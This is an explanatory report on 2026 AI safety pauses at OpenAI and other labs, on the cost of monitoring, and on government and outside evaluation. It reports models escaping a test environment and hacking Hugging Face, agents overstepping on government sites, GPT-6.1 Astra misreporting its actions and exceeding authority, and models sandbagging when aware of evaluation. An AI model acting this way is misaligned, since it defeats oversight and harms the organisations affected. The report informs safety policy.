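In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, as it normally does for such tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The research model behind most of this was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was not involved.

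日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service the models were misusing became unstable and went down on 4 July, and that staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The timing suggests that the outage, rather than a safety monitor, revealed the misuse. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring at the time focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs and didn't cover all other research in which models used tools.

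OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and on 26 August it published a report in which it called the break-in a "warning shot". Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing power for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company that investors might value at $1 trillion, but changing how it did research cost OpenAI far more.

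OpenAI tested its production safeguards against the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it. That may be right, but OpenAI was judging its own products in hindsight. Testers need to turn those safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so OpenAI couldn't rely on them during testing and had to pay for stronger isolation and wider monitoring.

### What OpenAI stopped, and when

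OpenAI's first response was to stop using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work case by case. In early August Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios reported. Over the following weeks the stoppages grew:

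| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two concerns |
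| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot |
| Announced on 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety tests |

These stoppages were only partial. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting for a secure enough environment, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That order is slight evidence of its priorities, since it could have started with the work closest to a product.

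OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, five days after it began. Earlier that day, the company had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but obtained only public information (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In another, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI attributes the pause to the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, rather than to the incidents on government websites.

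The pause didn't affect ChatGPT or the API, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI did abandon the training run in which the escape happened. The run's rewards already penalised this kind of behaviour, which evidently wasn't enough, so the company planned a new run with more alignment training. Abandoning the run wasted the computing power already used on it, so OpenAI lost more than the eleven days, but it hasn't disclosed how much computing power that was.

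### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but held it back on 28 September. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to improve considerably on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls this a delay, but Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

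GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authority and whether it reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. These failures are worse together than separately. For example, if an agent asked to tidy a shared folder also deletes a colleague's files, its owner can restore them, provided the agent reports the deletion.

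Of the stoppages in 2026, the shelving of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a product for alignment. The model was close to launch, and OpenAI could have sold the model's extra persistence as a feature. But the company had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna earlier that month, so customers already had new models to buy. Shelving GPT-6.1 would have been a bigger sacrifice if a rival had been clearly ahead or OpenAI's best model had been a year old.

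### Did the rules work, or did it take an incident?

OpenAI's framework didn't prevent the July break-in. Its rules for development applied only to models rated Critical, and no model had that rating yet. The first halt in July and the decision to extend monitoring were therefore both reactions to an incident.

The August stoppages had two causes, the break-in and Astra's abilities. OpenAI gave both as reasons for the slowdown but didn't say how long it would have lasted with only one of them, so their effects are hard to separate. Once OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, its own rules obliged it to slow down until it had suitable safeguards. It would probably have had to delay some of Astra's development even without the break-in.

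The September incident is better evidence for the new controls. Monitoring software caught an escape quickly, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days over an event it considered less serious than July's. It had become willing to accept more disruption to deal with a smaller problem. However, OpenAI had extended that monitoring because of the July incident.

Ordinary pre-release testing worked as intended with GPT-6.1, but OpenAI hasn't published the pass mark. Its motives are also harder to judge because it announced the decision to shelve the model three days after the second pause became public and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The company may have set a higher standard because so many people were watching. Shelving a model when rogue agents aren't in the news would be stronger evidence of its commitment to safety.

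OpenAI acted without a government order in each of these cases. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra, and in the week the second pause became public, Trump told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". OpenAI seems to have needed an incident before it would accept strict controls on research. It already had rules for releases, and it appears to have given them more weight after seeing what could go wrong.

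### The price of monitoring

OpenAI says its research monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the share varies substantially between kinds of work. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to police other models, which is too high. If a job needs 100 chips for inference and monitoring adds 20, the monitors take up a sixth of the 120 chips. A cluster also does work that the monitors don't cover. Suppose a reinforcement learning run spends 70% of its computing power on the model's attempts at tasks and the rest on updating the weights. Monitoring the attempts adds 20% of 70, so the run needs 14% more computing power. With the same number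 of chips, a ten-week run would take about ten days longer.

Ten days is a noticeable delay when leading models are as close as they were in September 2026, but a lab could survive it. It is also shorter than the two-week pause that followed the break-in, so preventing even one such pause would make up for the time monitoring added to that run. Nobody knows how often monitoring will prevent one, and the monitors also cover many runs in which nothing goes wrong. Whether monitoring saves time overall therefore depends on how common serious incidents would be without it.

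OpenAI doesn't intend to bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. eWeek expects the cost to reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. A smaller lab might find a 14% increase difficult to afford, while a large one can spread the engineering work over many more runs. Compulsory monitoring could therefore make the biggest labs safer and also protect them from competition.

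The 20% leaves out most of the engineering and the monitoring of customers' use. OpenAI rebuilt its research environments so that an attacker who broke into one part shouldn't be able to reach the rest, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It has said only that this work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

### False alarms and locked-away tools

Customers encounter safeguards mostly when they wrongly flag something. When OpenAI announced Astra's release, it warned that the new protections might mistake legitimate activity for hacking or unauthorised behaviour, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review a flagged action before the model continues, while a task run through the API stops.

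False alarms disrupt long tasks most, because each step is another chance for one. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, a task with 1,000 steps would have about a 63% chance of being stopped at least once. At one in ten thousand, the chance would be about 10%. These rates are hypothetical, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones, but they show how a safeguard that hardly anyone notices in a chat could ruin an agent's overnight job. Selling agents for long tasks gives OpenAI a commercial reason to make its safeguards more accurate, but also a temptation to make them more lenient.

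OpenAI accepts that limiting Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities prevents some agencies and businesses from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems while AI-assisted attacks on them are increasing. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that these abilities would help defenders fix serious flaws but could make attackers more effective if released without safeguards. OpenAI's separate Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders more capable tools, but vetting suits a large bank with a security department better than a small hospital, which may need the help more.

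Delay can therefore reduce safety as well as increase it, depending on who else has similar tools. Holding Astra back prevents attacks as long as it is far better at hacking than anything available to criminals. If criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere, the restrictions mainly hold back defenders. A lab can reduce this harm by using the model to find flaws itself and reporting them, as OpenAI was doing with the two previously unknown flaws that Astra discovered in testing, but it can't check every company's private systems that way.

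### Is it really a trade-off?

Some safeguards fit the race models' assumption that safety only slows a team down. Isolating a training environment, for example, doesn't make the model better at writing code. But the July break-in also hit OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so isolation protects property the company would pay to protect anyway.

Some alignment work has made products better. Training from human ratings began as research into getting models to do what people want, and it helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. GPT-6.1's failure to report its own actions would be a fault in any product, because a customer who has to check everything an agent has done saves much less time by using it. If OpenAI can train the next model to be more honest about its work, both customers and safety researchers will benefit.

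Persistence is harder to get right, because an agent that tries another route when the first one fails is more useful, but sometimes it has no permission to take that other route. Training it to give up at every obstacle would make it safe but nearly useless. The ideal agent would work around a broken link but stop when it reached something it wasn't allowed to access. Jain's remarks suggest that OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-6.1 to make this distinction reliably. Until labs can do that, they have to choose between a more capable agent and a more obedient one, and only better alignment research can reduce that tradeoff.

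Before July 2026, OpenAI had left gaps in monitoring research, which customers never see and which doesn't help sell products the way honest reporting and sensible persistence do.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic said in August 2026 that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Altman had said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

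北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which Claude models had got out of an outside partner's test environment and reached real systems. The partner's network settings were wrong, so this was partly a security failure. Two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training.

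That last step makes the contrast with OpenAI smaller than the public statements suggest, though "non-essential" could cover very little. If each engineer Anthropic moved costs it $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, 150 of them cost $75 million a year, several times the estimate for the computing power in OpenAI's investigation. Anthropic also gives up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built.

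Anthropic had already given up some usefulness in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". This was more like OpenAI's limits on Astra than its pauses in training, because customers got a weaker tool but didn't have to wait for training to resume.

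Investors can add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI, although another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Such disagreements do a lab little harm while it can raise money easily, but they would matter more if a long pause left it short of revenue.

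Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have announced a comparable halt. It may have had no similar incident, or it may have dealt with problems privately. A lab that discloses its pauses will look more troubled than one that doesn't, which is a reason not to rank labs by the number of delays they announce.

### Did delay cost OpenAI customers?

There is little sign that delaying Astra for safety work cost OpenAI revenue. The delay was shorter than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish it anyway. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that demand for Astra was so high after its release that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones.

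If a company is turning away customers, it isn't clear that being a few weeks late lost it many. But some may have signed long contracts with a rival in August, and that loss wouldn't have been visible while Astra had a queue. Business customers' renewals over the following year would be a better measure of the loss than demand in the first week.

When computing power is short, as it was when sign-ups closed, a chip that runs a monitor can't serve a paying subscriber, so Astra's safeguards may have reduced the number of people OpenAI could sell to, even though plenty wanted to buy. In that situation the company loses revenue from a lack of capacity rather than damage to its reputation, and monitoring that uses less computing power would increase sales more than weaker safety rules would.

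OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It hasn't published a figure, and it had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage because it was arguing for common rules that would also slow its rivals. The claim is still plausible, because a delay in training may not affect sales until the next model is due, months later. Good demand in September therefore doesn't rule out a disadvantage.

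The largest sum anyone has linked to safety is OpenAI's share offering. On 11 September Altman told Fortune that the company wouldn't go public in 2026 and that, "given everything happening with safety", doing so now would be ill-advised. He said OpenAI needed the freedom to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest. If a listed company stopped training for two weeks, it would have to justify the decision to more people than a private company would.

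Safety probably wasn't the deciding reason for OpenAI to delay going public, though. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, cites a New York Times report from June, before the break-in, that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting until 2027. One of the main considerations was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled after its own $85 billion offering. Markets were still unsettled in September. If OpenAI would have waited anyway, delaying for safety cost it nothing extra, and Altman was giving a second reason for a decision the company had largely made. Better evidence would be OpenAI turning down a good opportunity to sell shares because it needed more time for safety work.

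## Governments as testers of unreleased models

OpenAI made the decisions behind all the delays described so far. When a lab shows a government an unreleased model, the lab normally keeps the right to choose the launch date, but officials may find something that makes them want a delay. People often confuse this testing with other government actions, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the lab refuses.

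| What the government does | If the lab refuses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test: examines a model the lab has offered | The lab can release the model untested | The UK institute's cyber tests of Astra |
| Request to delay: asks for a later or narrower release | The lab can go ahead, but may fear reprisals | GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |
| Condition of sale: buys only on certain terms | The lab loses that customer | An agency that buys only tested models |
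| Licence: forbids release without permission | The lab breaks the law if it releases the model | China's control over which AI products its citizens can use |

The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says the Chinese government can veto both AI products and their output.

Governments can also order a company to withdraw a model already on sale, as the United States did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Other companies could still release their models without permission, so the order did not amount to a licensing requirement.

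### How a government test works

The lab and the testing body first agree on which risks to examine and how to protect the lab's secrets. CAISI's agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The lab then gives the testers access to the model, typically over the internet, so the weights stay on the lab's computers. Government staff do most of the testing.

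Government testers test a model with its safeguards off and also try to get past the safeguards, as a criminal customer might. The two tests can give very different results, because a model may be able to plan a serious attack but reliably refuse to. AISI has also begun testing the monitors that labs use internally. It has found that giving an agent more computing power changes how capable it appears, so a model that testers stop too early can look safer than it is.

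The testers send their findings to the lab, which decides whether to fix the problem, delay the model or release it as planned. Neither CAISI nor AISI has to publish everything it finds, and neither can block a release.

### Tests that changed a safeguard

The best-documented changes date from 2025. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others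 by retraining its classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies.

Anthropic made a larger change after government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of just blocking that technique.

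These accounts come from the labs, which chose what to disclose, and any company has obvious reasons to fix a flaw that could let someone take over a customer's session. The accounts still show that government testers can find problems the lab has missed.

Findings with no quick fix are harder for a lab to act on. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had released Astra 25 days earlier, partly because the model had always stayed within authorised targets in the company's own test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the day AISI published its report, but cited its own tests, so there is no good evidence that AISI influenced the decision.

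### From the 2024 agreements to the 2026 order

Britain established its institute in 2023, and the institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, access and staff. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August. By the end of the year the two institutes had published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025 and kept the testing programme.

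OpenAI and Anthropic began sharing models well before the US government forced a lab to take a model offline, so fear of a shutdown doesn't explain why they started. They may have hoped that cooperating would spare them stricter rules.

The US government took more interest in testing unreleased models after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to The Decoder, the debate over Mythos probably helped shape the executive order that followed. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that President Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but pulled back because he worried it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. Officials had also considered a 90-day review period, but the final order set a maximum of 30 days, according to the legal news site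 Mondaq.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get it. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

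This framework is narrower than CAISI's testing because it covers models based only on their cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had mediocre hacking ability would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role in the framework.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House hadn't disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose its early access to American models.

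The order has produced a framework, but outsiders can't tell how the agencies apply it. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate accord, which is public and also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

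### What the UK institute found in Astra

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, examined whether models could find their own way through a company network. AISI's earlier simulated networks contained vulnerabilities that its experts had arranged into a route for an attacker to follow. For its newest test, Zero Energy, AISI built a network with no deliberately planted way in and had the security design reviewed.

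GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra results are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a 50% chance of success in each run would succeed in all 12 only about once in 4,000 sets of runs.

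Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports a median cost of $168. Many security consultants charge more than that for a day's work, so the cost alone wouldn't stop many attackers who had such a model without its safeguards.

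The test had serious limits. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and they might have done worse without it. The network also had no security team, which would have had several hours to notice the intruder. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can find and carry out a long attack on their own, but weaker evidence that they could succeed against a well-defended company.

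Even so, test results have changed a lot since the spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an older test from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Governments that want to continue measuring new models therefore have to keep paying for harder tests.

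AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They are most relevant to the part of OpenAI's definition that covers carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. But OpenAI had confirmed that rating for GPT-6 Astra three months earlier, and both models were already on sale. Publishing the results was more useful to people who defend networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

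### Could OpenAI have refused to delay GPT-5.6?

In June 2026 OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to start with a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

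Altman told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. When OpenAI announced the limited preview two days later, it wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which is much less intrusive than having each customer approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on the launch, supports Altman's version, describing the customers as around 20 government-approved organisations.

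OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It argued that this kind of government access shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer networks. Altman called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restrictions lasted at least 12 days.

OpenAI probably had the legal right to refuse. Trump's order had disclaimed any power to require approval, and a Lawfare podcast with former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to require vetting. But the government had just shown that it could take a model off the market by other means.

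Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

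Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 after 19 days. To get the controls lifted, it agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls had been "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Executives at other labs could easily take that as a warning to cooperate with the government.

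A request is meaningfully voluntary only if a company can refuse without expecting the government to punish it. By that standard, OpenAI's consent was at best partly voluntary, because Fable 5 was still offline when the company had to decide. No one has reported an explicit threat against OpenAI. The company also had other reasons to agree, since it expected the preview to last only a couple of weeks and was helping to design the new framework.

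Some critics go further and say the arrangement is effectively licensing. The Center for American Progress makes this argument from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the preview. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

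The description fits what happened in June fairly well. It is less convincing as a description of the whole system, because a White House official said OpenAI volunteered its plan to delay Astra that August, and OpenAI presented the release in September as its own decision. However, OpenAI may have learned from June to offer a delay before anyone asked for one. If so, the official account would be accurate, but OpenAI would still have been under pressure.

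The June arrangement was worse than a licence in one respect. A company applying for a licence can usually read the requirements and appeal if the government refuses. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, so it couldn't know what evidence would end the delay, and the public couldn't judge whether officials were responding to a real danger. In AISI's later test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run while both Astra models succeeded, yet paying customers got GPT-6 Astra within days of its launch. The strictness of the restrictions doesn't seem to have matched how dangerous the models were, although officials in June couldn't have known how Sol would compare with a later model, and Astra had stronger safeguards.

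### What the labs get out of it

Government testers can offer knowledge that a private company can't easily buy. Intelligence agencies study real attacks and know about weaknesses they can't discuss publicly. Under Trump's order, officials can share the results of the NSA's classified tests with developers. A lab that learns its model is better at hacking than expected can strengthen its safeguards before criminals discover that ability.

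Testing also spreads some of the responsibility. If a model later causes harm, the lab can point out that the government examined it first. This defence is weak if the testers looked only at what the model could do with its safeguards off, or couldn't check the final version, because such a test doesn't justify a general endorsement.

Cooperation also earns goodwill and a chance to influence the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest companies had read the unpublished framework, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that already knows the standard can prepare for it and may avoid losing weeks finding out what it requires. The American Enterprise Institute similarly argues that licensing in general can protect established firms from newcomers.

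In return, the lab accepts a risk of delay and has to trust another organisation with its secrets. The order requires protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but every extra group with access to a model could leak information, and its systems are another place from which the model can cause damage. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. It has since tightened security, but the incident shows that government testers need much the same isolation and monitoring as the labs.

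Political pressure may be the most serious risk. A government that can delay a launch could extract concessions, and the James Madison Institute warns that these might begin with public safety and end with what a model is allowed to say. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the White House gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. This would be hard to detect under a secret framework. When the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, which made it harder for outsiders to trust that the shutdown was only about security.

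### What governments get out of it

Testing unreleased models gives governments time and a source of information besides the lab. AISI found that leading models with published weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders already have four to seven months before anyone can download a comparable model, and a 30-day head start adds another month. Trump's order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which could make good use of that extra month.

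A government that relies on voluntary testing sees only what labs choose to show it. A lab can offer access late, leave out an internal model or stop cooperating. Testers don't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are published, and AISI has tested models from DeepSeek and other developers this way. But by then it is too late to improve the model's safeguards.

Using test results to punish labs could make the dependence worse. CAISI and the office that shut down Fable 5 both belong to the Commerce Department, so a lab that reports a problem to one may worry about what the other will do. The Atlantic Council recommends letting the department restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. It also describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Requiring a written finding would make arbitrary shutdowns less likely, but it would give labs more reason to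 hide things from CAISI. To address this danger, the Atlantic Council proposes that the threshold for a review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. For an unreleased model, though, the government would still need a way to find out what the lab had built.

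## Outside evaluators and what makes them independent

Government testers mostly see the models that labs choose to send them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give private organisations more access, letting them work inside the companies and study how each trains and uses models that the public may never see.

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or checks its safety claims. An embedded evaluator does the same work from inside the lab, with access close to an employee's. Both need the lab's permission to examine its models, so neither is fully independent. One evaluator might refuse the lab's money but need its approval to publish. Another might be free to publish but have only a weekend to test the model.

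### What independence consists of

Money is the most obvious way to influence an evaluator. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator that needs the next contract may still worry, as accounting firms do, about losing it after a harsh report.

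Independence also depends on who chooses the questions. OpenAI sometimes lets outside teams apply their own methods to a broad subject, such as whether GPT-5 would deceive its overseers, and sometimes asks them to check OpenAI's own work. When it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether a criminal could do the same and reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. Outside reviewers studied the method for several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. It argued that few organisations outside the big labs could repeat such an expensive experiment. That is probably true, but reviewers in this position can judge only the experiment the lab chose to run.

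An evaluator that writes its own questions may still reveal them to the lab by running them on the lab's computers, and the lab could then train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a method that avoids this because Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Evaluators also differ in how much they can see. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up Codex, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. That is much more than a customer gets, but the list doesn't include training data or records of how OpenAI's staff used the model. Time also limits what evaluators can do, and few get the two months it took to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

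Labs have kept the most control over publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before they publish anything. They also classify as confidential the terms of the agreement, any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and that model's outputs. Under such a contract, an evaluator that found a serious problem in a model OpenAI later shelved would need permission to tell the public about the problem or the restriction. OpenAI does give permission in practice, and METR disclosed in its report on Sol that the company's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

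Finally, an evaluator's independence also depends on who decides when the work ends. A lab rarely needs to dismiss an evaluator, because it can choose not to invite them back for the next model.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

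A model can do harm inside the lab long before customers get it, for example by running copies of itself without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. Testing before release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

Risk also depends on the safeguards around the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator could have tested that research model for months without finding the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

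Apollo's third reason is that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. In September 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found evidence that it was deliberately underperforming and was often aware of being evaluated. Evaluators usually detect this awareness by reading the model's chain of thought. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested (Apollo Research, 2026). But a more capable model may hide its suspicion, and OpenAI has found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did. An evaluator with access to records of the model's real work inside the lab can compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests.

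Final testing is still necessary because criminals attack the version that customers can use, with its final safeguards in place. Transformer reported that when AISI couldn't check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, OpenAI answered that its external testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. Those testers may have been right, but OpenAI had organised the campaigns itself. Deeper access to the training process wouldn't have shown whether the final safeguards worked.

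### Levels of access, and audits of whole companies

"Access" can mean anything from a customer account to a copy of the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a paper from January 2026, separates access to the model, information about it and the time available. It then proposes three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab |
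|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator can see or change some of what customers can't | Substantial |
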